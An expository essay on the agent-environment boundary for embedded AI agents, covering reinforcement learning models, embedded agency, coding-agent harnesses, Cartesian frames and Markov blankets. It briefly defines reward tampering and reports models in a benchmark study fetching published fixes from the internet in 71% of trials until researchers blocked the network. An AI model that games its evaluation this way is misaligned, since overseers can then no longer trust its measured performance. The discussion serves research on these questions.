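# Where an embedded AI agent ends and its environment begins

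## The agent and environment model, and what it leaves out

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them to pursue a goal. Theories of agents usually treat the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange signals. A real AI system is less separate from its environment. It runs on a computer in the same world it acts on, it depends on files that other programs can overwrite, and in some cases its actions can alter its code. Researchers call such a system an embedded agent. The physical world doesn't come divided into agent and environment, so anyone who wants to predict, test or restrict an embedded agent needs some account of where it ends.

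### The standard loop

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, together with a new state, and the cycle repeats:

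S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

In many problems the agent cannot see the whole state and gets only an observation, a partial reading of it.

Two functions describe the whole arrangement. The policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action; it gives the probability of each action a in state s. The dynamics, p(s′, r | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′ and the reward r. The agent's aim is to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return is a sum of future rewards and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

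Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The policy belongs to the agent, the dynamics function p belongs to the environment, and neither function contains the other. Learning changes the policy, but the rule for changing it is not part of p.

One of the textbook's examples shows how much the model simplifies. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its learning agent observes only whether the battery charge is high or low, and chooses between searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the charge is low, going back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the agent receives a reward of −3 and continues from a state of high charge. The model therefore treats a flat battery as an ordinary penalty, and it cannot represent a breakdown that damages the software making the choices.

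### The Cartesian boundary

Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, call the line between agent and environment in this model the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, defines it in the entry *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* as a line that only sensory information crosses inwards and only motor outputs cross outwards. Theorists commonly formalise the agent and environment as two separate computing machines, each of which reads what the other sends.

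Two standard examples break the boundary between agent and environment. In the first, a person eats a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how they think as well as what they see. The mushroom has changed π itself, but the model can represent only a new observation. In the second, an agent drops an anvil on its own head. In the model, this action leads to another observation, but the anvil destroys the agent, so no more observations arrive. According to the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this case against AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that cannot represent an outside event changing its own computation.

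These breaches come in degrees. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call an agent "sensitive" to a state of the world if that state changes how the agent's sensors, policy or actuators work. The clean boundary is the limiting case in which this sensitivity is zero. Even an ordinary simulated learner is somewhat sensitive, because the states that produce reward also drive updates to its policy, though the simulated world usually can't change which actions and senses it has. A simulated agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp is more sensitive, and a living organism is more sensitive still, because the world can rearrange every part of it.

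### What an embedded agent lacks

The best-known description of the problem is an informal comparison of two characters in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and they argue that most current theories of rational action describe only agents of this kind.

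The first thing Emmy lacks is a function to optimise. Alexei's game turns button presses into pixels, so he can compare the results of different presses and pick the best. Emmy's choice is one of the facts about her environment, and only one choice will happen. If she knows her own workings well enough to be certain that she will not take action A, then P(A) = 0. The usual formula for the probability of a result B given that action, P(B and A) / P(A), is then 0/0, so the standard calculation gives her no reason to prefer one action to another.

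Emmy also has no well-defined channels for input and output. The world is bigger than she is and may contain copies of her. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether Emmy's decision controls one body or both. Demski and Garrabrant note that the answer depends on how she draws the boundary around herself.

Emmy is also too small for textbook Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a set of complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that conflict with the evidence. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis, because an exact model of the world would include an exact model of Emmy, which would be as large as Emmy.

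Finally, Alexei can regard himself as an indivisible atom, whereas Emmy is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. She can therefore improve herself, but she can also damage herself, lose her original goals in the process, or start a subprocess that works against her. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these features as four separate problems. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and copies of it can exist because the environment is large.

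They note that a theorist who sets up a decision problem and then tries out different agents in it has already divided the world into an agent and the rest, with an agent-shaped hole in it. They write that this division "is most of the work", and the agent-environment loop takes it as given.

### A coding agent in seven parts

AI agents that write software make the question concrete. A typical one is a language model that repairs or extends a program by running commands on a computer. A description of it at work must include at least seven parts.

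| Part | What it is | What can change it during a task |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained numbers that turn input text into output text | Usually nothing |
| Running context | The text the model reads at the current step | The harness, at every step |
| Harness | The software that runs the model as an agent: its loop, tools, memory and permissions | Its developers, or any command with write access to its files |
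| Memory file | Notes that outlast the running context | Commands from the model, or the user |
| Code repository | The program that needs work | Commands from the model, or other programmers |
| Test script | The code that scores the work | Its owner, or any command with write access to it |
| User | The person who sets the task | Whatever that person reads, including the model's messages |

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts interact in OpenAI's Codex. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions and a list of tools, and sends the resulting text to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back, repeating this until the model produces a message. Every model has a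 context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once, so when the text grows too long the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A memory file also helps with this limit by keeping information outside the window. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, score agents by running a program's tests to see whether the repair worked.

The loop of observation and action fits this system with the agent's boundary in more than one place. If the agent is the weights alone, its observations are the text in the context, its actions are the pieces of text it produces, and the harness is part of the environment. If the agent is the weights, context and harness together, its actions are commands and its observations are their results. The memory file is harder to place, because it is an ordinary file on a disk, like those in the repository,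 but its contents shape what the system does later.

Engineers use "agent" for different parts of a system, so their vocabulary does not settle where the agent ends. Bolin uses "agent" for the harness, and describes the agent as querying the model. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, counts tools and memory among the things an agent's loop uses, and describes the harness as a scaffold around the agent. The United Nations University avoids the choice by proposing to evaluate the whole deployed system, including its permissions and recovery procedures.

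An agent's measured performance can depend on its harness as well as its model. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model weights and tasks fixed and changed only the harness configuration. One version showed the model its full history and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened old tool results and responded when the model repeated a failing step. With a window of 20,480 tokens (the units of text a model reads), the first version solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second solved 72. The gap shrank as the window grew, and nearly closed at 262,144 tokens. *How good is your harness?*, an analysis of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, reports that choosing the best harness improves results about as much as choosing the best model.

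Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a much smaller effect. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and, as a control, repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Large differences appeared only in particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode, for example, scored 8 to 9 points below both other harnesses with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another. The control is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on single runs. The study does not overturn Lewis's result, which concerns a deliberately small window.

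Even a large and reliable effect would not settle where the agent ends and its environment begins. Replacing the repository with a harder one would also change the score, and nobody concludes that the repository is part of the agent.

The parts can also change. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a method that changes model weights, task solutions and the harness together, including the part of the harness that evaluates the work. The agent's channels to the outside world also depend on settings. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the internet in 71% of their trials. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network.

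### Three tools for describing a boundary

Attempts to define the boundary precisely rely on three ideas from statistics and the study of causation, which can all be explained using the example of a rainy day.

A causal graph is a diagram in which each point stands for a variable, meaning anything that can take different values, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. For example, rain makes people open umbrellas and wets the pavement, so a graph of these variables has one arrow from rain to umbrellas and another from rain to the pavement.

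Two variables are conditionally independent if, once a third is known, neither gives any information about the other. Open umbrellas are ordinarily good evidence that the pavement is wet, but they add no evidence once it is known whether it is raining: P(wet | umbrellas, rain) = P(wet | rain). The reinforcement learning model depends on a condition of this kind, the Markov property, which means that once the present state and action are known, the earlier history does not help predict what comes next.

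An intervention sets a variable from outside a system to see what else changes. Seeing umbrellas is evidence of rain, but handing them out does not cause it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who carries an umbrella hoping to make it rain. Lewis's experiment intervened on the harness and kept the weights and tasks the same, so the difference in results is evidence of what the harness causes, not just what it correlates with.

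### What depends on the answer, and five ways to give one

Reward tampering means raising the measured reward by changing the process that measures it, instead of doing the intended task. Whether an edit to the test script is an attack on something outside the agent or a change to the agent itself depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. An agent's self-model, its representation of its own workings and future actions, has to cover the memory file if the file is part of the agent, but can treat it as one more object in the world if not. A limit on what an AI may influence has to specify which things are outside the AI and off limits. A rule against altering the user's files, for example, means little until someone has decided whether the memory file is one of them.

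Five accounts of the boundary are in use. The first treats the boundary as a modeller's choice, so a thing is an agent only relative to a frame, meaning a selection of variables, inputs, outputs and a goal. The second places the boundary at a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside statistically independent of the outside. The third is causal and uses interventions to identify agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different consequences. The fourth is functional and counts anything that plays the right role in an agent's thinking as part of the agent, so tools and notes can qualify wherever they are. The fifth starts with a physical model of the world that contains no agent and adds a bridge hypothesis, a belief about which physical events are the agent's own observations or actions.

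## The boundary as a modeller's choice

The simplest account of the boundary is that whoever models a system chooses which parts to call the agent, and nothing in the world fixes that choice. A different choice gives a different model that may be just as correct. Much of the case for this view comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers routinely redraw the boundary.

### The reinforcement learning convention

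*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. Under this rule, a robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to its environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. The reward is also outside the agent. A robot or an animal presumably computes its rewards inside its body, but the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will. The agent may still know a great deal about its environment, just as a person can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

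The rule can locate the boundary only once the modeller has specified an agent, because what the agent can change depends on which decisions the modeller has given it. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot arm learns to move smoothly, and its actions are the voltages for its motors. In another, a learning system runs a vat of bacteria that produces chemicals. Its actions are target temperatures, which it passes to lower-level controllers that operate the heaters. A complicated robot may contain several agents at once, and the high-level decisions of one can be part of the state that another one faces. Sutton and Barto conclude that choosing the states, actions and rewards determines the boundary, and that people can place it differently for different purposes.

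They also set an exercise about driving a car. The driver's actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the turning forces on the tyres, the twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one, or whether the choice is free.

The model in the coding agent can usually write whatever it likes in its memory file, but it can't change its own weights. Applied literally, the rule would therefore give more reason to count the file as part of the agent than the weights. That would be a problem for a theory of what agents are made of, but Sutton and Barto offer the rule as a way to set up learning tasks, and it works for that purpose.

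If control sets the boundary, the boundary should move as control grows. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings, and uses these changes to define building knowledge. For example, a beginner learning to drive might treat turning the wheel as an action and the car's path as an observation, while an experienced driver treats turning the car left as a single action. On this view, a system's boundary may change over its life even if its purpose stays the same.

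In a causal model, the modeller also chooses which variables to explain and which to take as given. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the division between agent and environment suggests how to separate them. Each agent therefore has its own division of the variables.

### One learner under two descriptions

Redrawing the boundary can change quantities that theorists usually treat as properties of the problem. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play Atari games from the screen. Because the original screens have a high resolution, programmers commonly shrink them before a neural network reads them. The shrinking can count as part of the environment, in which case the agent receives small screens, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. The code is the same in both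 cases, and many learning algorithms behave identically.

The optimal value function, Q\*(s, a), differs between the two descriptions because their states differ. Q\*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Many algorithms try to learn Q\*, and proofs that they work often assume realizability, which means that the learner can represent Q\*. Because Q\* differs, this assumption can hold under one description and fail under the other.

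Jiang gives a minimal example, restated here in terms of screens. Two large screens, A and B, appear equally often, and there is a single button. Pressing it earns a reward of 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B. The shrinking step makes the two screens identical, and the only function available to the learner predicts a reward of 0.5 every time.

| | Shrinking is part of the agent | Shrinking is part of the environment |
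|---|---|---|
| States | A and B | One small screen |
| Reward for pressing | 1 on A, 0 on B | 1 half the time, otherwise 0 |
| Optimal value Q\* | 1 on A, 0 on B | 0.5 |
| Realizability | Fails | Holds |
| Guaranteed expected reward | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row comes from a standard type of guarantee, which bounds the learner's expected reward v from below:

v ≥ v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

v\* is the best possible expected reward, which is 0.5 in both descriptions. C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. The error from fitting the data, ε, is 0. ε_approx is the average squared gap between Q\* and the closest function the learner has. If the shrinking step is inside the agent, ε_approx is ½(1 − 0.5)² + ½(0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because rewards never fall below 0. If the shrinking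 step is in the environment, ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. The learner's real expected reward is 0.5 either way, because all it can do is press the button.

The best policy can change as well. In another of Jiang's examples, a game ends with a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of getting 1 is 0.9 after careful play and 0.5 after careless play. The final draw can also be described as a move into one of two rooms, with the same probability of entering room A. One button gives the 1 in room A, and another gives it in room B. An expert who can see which room it is in always presses the right button, so it has no reason to play carefully beforehand. A learner who can't tell the rooms apart does best by playing carefully and always pressing the button for room A. This learner would learn nothing about careful play from recordings of the expert, even though the expert's policy is optimal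 for the expert's boundary.

Data cannot always show which description is right. Jiang proves that for some sets of functions, no algorithm can use a finite sample of ordinary data to determine whether realizability holds much more reliably than by tossing a coin. Unless exactly the same state comes up twice, a random reward looks the same as a reward that follows a fixed but hidden rule. An experimenter who could return the system to an earlier state and try again could tell the difference, but what counts as the same state also depends on the boundary. Restoring a copy of the computer's memory, including its random number generator, makes the rest of the game unfold identically every time, whereas repeating the earlier observations and actions may not.

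Whether the environment stays the same over time also depends on the boundary. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies games in which several agents learn at once. The rules of the whole game never change, so a description of all the agents together contains no drift. But each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it drifts as they learn. Suppose that two robots score a point whenever both go left. If one robot's partner goes left 90% of the time, going left is worth 0.9 points on average to that robot. If the partner shifts to 50%, the same move is worth 0.5. Malenfant shows that, under certain conditions, a pattern shared by one agent's successful attempts will survive for at least a certain number of rounds, and that doubling the speed at which its partners learn roughly halves this minimum.

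### Whether a system is an agent at all

The mathematics of the standard loop doesn't determine which side is the agent. One common definition treats an agent as a function that takes the history of signals and gives probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a function that takes the history and gives probabilities for the next observation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

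*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something has agency always depends on the observer's choices. The paper builds on a 2009 definition from the philosophy of biology by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which it presents as four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The observer has to make a choice for each condition, and Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame.

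The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary. Depending on what the person is doing, it can make sense to count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

Whether a system is the source of its own actions is clear enough in extreme cases. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. In general, though, an observer needs a causal model to decide, and the answer can depend on which variables the model includes.

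Attributing goals to a system is difficult because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Research on inferring rewards from behaviour has an exact version of this problem. A reward of zero for every outcome makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a system does. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

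Whether a policy adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed policy that gives a different action in each state adapts if any difference in its output counts, but not if it must respond to the same input in a new way.

Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical, and they leave for future work a rigorous definition of a reference frame and a formal proof that agency depends on one. Their argument also has a gap, because the conclusion covers every measurement of agency but several of the supporting claims don't cover every case. For example, they claim that two plausible sets of causal variables sometimes give opposite verdicts, and that many systems are adaptive under one frame and not under another. Some systems, perhaps including birds, could still count as agents under every plausible frame, and others under none. Abel and colleagues could reply that deciding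 which frames are plausible is one more choice, but they would still have to show that this choice is as open as the others.

### Cartesian frames

A mathematical theory already existed for one part of a frame, the division between agent and environment. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) defines a Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W as a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of options for the environment, and · is a function that combines an option a from A with an option e from E to give a possible world, a · e. Garrabrant co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, and the theory is partly a response to the problems described there. Each frame has a clean line between agent and environment, as Alexei's video game does, but *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats this line as one way of dividing the world, so the same worlds can have many frames.

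In Garrabrant's basic example, a person decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. In a table of this example, the rows are the person's options, the columns are the environment's possible states, and the entries are the four possible worlds.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |

An event is a set of worlds. "The person has an umbrella", for example, is the set {ur, us}. The agent can ensure an event S if it has an option that leads to S whatever the environment does, and can prevent S if it has an option that avoids S whatever the environment does. It controls S if it can do both. In symbols, the events that the agent can ensure are:

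Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W | ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, a · e ∈ S}

The formula for the events it can prevent is the same, except that the last ∈ becomes ∉. It controls the events that belong to both sets.

In the table, the agent controls S if one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. The person controls {ur, us}, because the top row is inside it and the bottom row is outside. For the same reason, the person controls {nr, ns}, the event of having no umbrella. The person controls no other event. For example, the person does not control rain, the set {ur, nr}, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny world.

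An agent observes an event if it can make its choices depend on whether the event happens. Formally, an event S is observable if, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option that gives the same result as a₀ whenever the world is in S and the same result as a₁ whenever it isn't. The person can't observe rain because that would require an option that leads to ur in the rain and ns in the sun, and neither row does this. The person observes only the trivial events: the empty set, which never happens, and W, which always does.

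If the person can check the weather first, the table gains two rows. Carrying the umbrella only in the rain leads to ur or ns, and carrying it only in the sun leads to nr or us. The person can now observe rain and control whether the umbrella matches the weather, which is the event {ur, ns}.

Further frames over the same four worlds give very different agents. Leaving aside the trivial events, they compare as follows.

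| Frame | Agent's options | Environment's options | What the agent controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who can't see the weather | Umbrella or none | Rain or sun | Having an umbrella | Nothing |
| Person who sees the weather | Four policies | Rain or sun | Having an umbrella; matching the weather | Rain |
| Powerless bystander | One | All four worlds | Nothing | Everything |
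| Person and weather as one agent | All four worlds | One | Everything | Nothing |

The last two rows illustrate a general theorem that no event is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option. Suppose the agent can observe S, and its choice can still decide whether S happens after the environment's option is fixed. The agent would then have an option that avoids S if S happens and brings S about if it doesn't, which is a contradiction. So the environment's option alone determines whether an observable event happens. Such an event can't be controllable, because the agent can bring about or prevent a controllable event whichever option the environment takes.

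Control also depends on which possibilities the modeller includes. Garrabrant adds a third column to the weather example, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. The same meteor world now appears in every row, so the person can't prevent any event that includes it or ensure any event that leaves it out. As a result, the person no longer controls anything, including the umbrella. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls this counterintuitive and mentions an operation that restores the person's control under the assumption that no meteor strikes.

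The theory also gives a precise account of how the frames a modeller can freely choose relate to each other. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats a corporation as an agent at one level of description, and its sales department and the people in it as agents at others. A personal assistant can be a subagent of both the sales department and the corporation without being a subagent of the finance department. If a mapping called a morphism runs from frame C to frame D, then D's agent is at least as powerful as C's. An operation called externalizing moves part of the agent into the environment. For the coding agent, externalizing the harness would turn a frame for the weights and harness together into a frame for the weights alone.

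The theory also makes some questions about the boundary less important. Standard models separate an agent's direct outputs from everything those outputs cause. In a Cartesian frame, an agent that can ensure an event can also ensure whatever follows from it. If turning the wheel always turns the car, the driver can ensure a left turn whether the modeller draws the boundary at the hands or at the tyres.

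But Cartesian frames don't help to find agents in the world. They assume the agent's freedom to choose, and a modeller can assign that freedom to anything. Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table gives a frame in which the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains, and this frame fits the definition equally well.

### Whether some frames are better than others

A fact can depend on a frame without being arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary. A passenger in a car and a pedestrian measure different speeds for the car, but each measurement is correct in its own frame, and a formula converts one into the other. The morphisms between Cartesian frames provide part of such a conversion for agents. Abel and colleagues have not yet given conversion rules for their reference frames, so their comparison with physics is still mostly undeveloped.

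One standard for choosing a frame is how well it matches the information that reaches the decision maker. In Jiang's examples, problems arise when the boundary gives the agent distinctions that the learner can't make, such as the difference between screens A and B. In the extreme case, the boundary puts the random number generator in the visible state of the environment. Every game then becomes predictable, and the optimal policy depends on knowing every dice roll in advance, which no real learner can do. The modeller can't choose which screens a network can tell apart, because that depends on the network. But this standard suits people who want to predict what the network will learn, while an engineer looking for a bug in the shrinking step has good reason to treat that step as part of the system.

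Abel and colleagues suggest another standard, by which the best frame would be the one that predicts or explains the most. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is useful to understand some systems as agents. For example, treating a working thermostat as if it wants the room to be warm lets us predict that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window, whereas treating a rock as if it wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. Abel and colleagues don't endorse this standard, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible.

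Some conclusions hold whichever frame we choose. Jiang notes that the expected return of a fixed policy is the same under every boundary, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. Jiang also develops guarantees whose assumptions refer to states only through the learner's own functions, averaged over data that the system would naturally produce. In the two-screen example, this method guarantees a reward of 0.5 wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang doesn't want theorists to give up boundary-dependent analyses, which are easier to carry out. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has the similar aim of separating the features of agency that survive redescription from those that depend on how we carve up the world. The coding agent has features of both kinds. If a command overwrote the memory file, that is true in every frame, but the choice of frame determines whether the agent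 changed itself or its environment.

Each of these standards depends on someone's purpose, so a defender of arbitrariness can point out that the modeller still has to choose a purpose. But once the purpose is clear, whether a frame serves it well is a matter of fact. The more practical worry is that people may choose a frame because it suits them. A developer who draws the boundary around the weights can truthfully say that the agent only produces text, while one who includes the harness has to say that the agent runs commands and deletes files.

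*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) rejects the idea that agency depends on an observer. It objects that many existing approaches model agents from the outside, so their conclusions can vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and it proposes to ground agency in the system itself. On this view, a system can initiate an action because it can follow laws at a higher, coarse-grained level that are independent of the laws of its parts, without breaking any physical law. A critic might reply that a coarse-grained level is also a description, because someone has to decide which parts to group together. But the modeller would have to choose only if several groupings produced systems with laws of their own, as seems likely for a corporation with departments and employees.

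## The boundary as a Markov blanket

If the boundary is more than a modeller's choice, something in the world has to mark it. One candidate is the pattern of statistical dependence among the world's parts. The inside of a living cell depends on its surroundings mostly through the membrane, so someone who knew the membrane's exact state might learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. If so, the membrane is a Markov blanket. Several theories of life and agency use such blankets to locate the edge of an agent.

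### What a Markov blanket is

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as an aid to reasoning with causal graphs. Let M stand for the inside variables, E for the outside variables and B for a set of variables between them. B is a Markov blanket if

p(M, E | B) = p(M | B) × p(E | B)

M and E are conditionally independent given B. Several sets can meet this condition, and most writers now use "Markov blanket" for the smallest. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that a variable's blanket in a causal graph consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows into) and its children's other parents.

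*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses a burglar alarm to show why a variable's blanket includes its children's other parents. The alarm detects movement, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause, but a power surge can also set it off. Surges and movement are ordinarily unrelated, but if you know that the alarm rang, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. The blanket of the movement variable therefore includes the surge, along with its parents, the burglar and the cat, and its child, the alarm. A neighbour called John telephones when he hears the alarm, and sometimes when he mistakes his tinnitus for it. The blanket of John's call contains only its parents, the alarm and the tinnitus.

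A small example shows how to measure the quality of a blanket. E is an outside bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A sensor, S, copies E and gets it wrong 10% of the time. An inner state, M, copies S and also gets it wrong 10% of the time. M differs from E when exactly one of the copies goes wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The information that M and E share is

I(M; E) = 1 − H(0.18) ≈ 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits

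Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability p occurs. Given S, however, M is uncertain only because the second copy may have gone wrong, and E provides no evidence about whether it did. So I(M; E | S) = 0, and S is a perfect blanket.

Now add a shortcut. M copies E directly, without error, 20% of the time, and otherwise copies S as before. Suppose that S is 1. M is then 1 with probability 0.92 if E is 1, and with probability 0.72 if E is 0. E is 1 in nine cases out of ten when S is 1, so the overall probability that M is 1 is 0.90. The leak is the uncertainty about M that disappears when we learn E:

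I(M; E | S) = H(0.90) − [0.9 × H(0.92) + 0.1 × H(0.72)] ≈ 0.469 − 0.448 ≈ 0.02 bits

The result is the same if S is 0. The leak is small because S already predicts E well, even though the shortcut operates a fifth of the time. A small leak is therefore weak evidence that no side channel exists.

Information from outside can reach the inside even through a perfect blanket. In the example without the shortcut, the leak is zero and M still carries 0.32 bits about E, all of which arrived through S. This conflicts with Possati (2025), *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, which holds that a system can draw inferences about its surroundings only where the blanket is less than perfect. The paper also treats the strength of a blanket as a quantity between 0 and 1 that varies from place to place, and this suits real boundaries.

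### Friston's use of the blanket

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role in his free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes things that persist, such as cells and brains, as if they were inferring the causes of whatever reaches them. The framework splits the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry influence outwards. The inside and outside affect each other only through these states. If we draw the coding agent's boundary around its weights and running context, the tool results and the user's messages are sensory states, and the tool calls and replies are active states.

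In this framework, free energy is an upper bound on −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that a model of the surroundings gives to the sensory input o. A system can lower its free energy by changing its internal state to fit the input, or by acting so that more probable inputs arrive. This description is justified only if the system has a stable long-run distribution of states as well as a blanket, and a smooth function links the expected internal state to the expected external state for each state of the blanket.

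Friston's best-known demonstration, published in 2013, is a simulated "primordial soup". Particles move through a thick fluid, affect one another only at short range, and settle into a blob. A third of them exert no electrochemical force on the rest. Friston recorded which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and identified their parents, children and children's other parents as the Markov blanket. The blanket particles surround the eight much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues find this arrangement unsurprising in a dense crowd of particles with short-range forces. They also object that the choice of eight was mostly arbitrary and that the record of influences left out the Newtonian forces.

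Pearson (October 2026) ran a more direct test in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, simulating two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. Under the right conditions, they form spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. Pearson compared the average concentration in each spot's core with the average in a ring just outside it, using about 96,000 snapshots of spots. The candidate blanket was the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge.

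Conditioning on the flow raised the information shared between inside and outside from about 0.11 bits to about 0.19 bits. (Pearson reports these figures in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) This is probably because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so both sides cause it. Similarly, if two people toss coins and a third reports only whether the coins match, the tosses are independent, but anyone who has heard the report can work out one from the other. The concentrations at the edge worked slightly better as a blanket, reducing the shared information to about 0.09 bits.

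Pearson then added a band of the surrounding surface to the blanket and measured what the inside shared with the area beyond the band. As a control, Pearson ran the same test on disks of equal size in places with no spot. The spots had a radius of about 21 pixels.

| Width of the band | Leak for spots (bits) | Leak for empty disks (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No band, flow only | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 pixels | 0.13 | 0.03 |
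| 16 pixels | 0.05 | About 0 |
| 24 pixels | About 0 | About 0 |

A band about as thick as the spot's radius is therefore a good blanket, but so is a thinner band around an arbitrary patch of the surface. Chemicals that spread by diffusion affect distant places only through nearer ones, so any region of the surface has a blanket if the band is thick enough. The test covers only one chemical system and compares averages at a single instant, whereas a blanket might need to include some history. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the presence of a blanket to distinguish organisms from their surroundings.

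### Modelling tools and real edges

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on the free energy principle conflates two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that shows which variables a statistician can ignore when estimating another. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. They compare the difference to that between contour lines, which exist only on a map, and mountains. They say the success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence that Friston blankets exist. The distinction matters especially to philosophers, some of whom have used blankets to argue about whether minds extend beyond the head.

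Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a signal from the patient's brain or a blow from a doctor's hammer can make neurons in the spinal cord fire and move the leg. If the signal from the brain is the inside, the firing of the spinal neurons is its child. The hammer blow is that child's other parent, so it belongs to the blanket. On Friston's scheme, the blow would count as one of the patient's sensory states.

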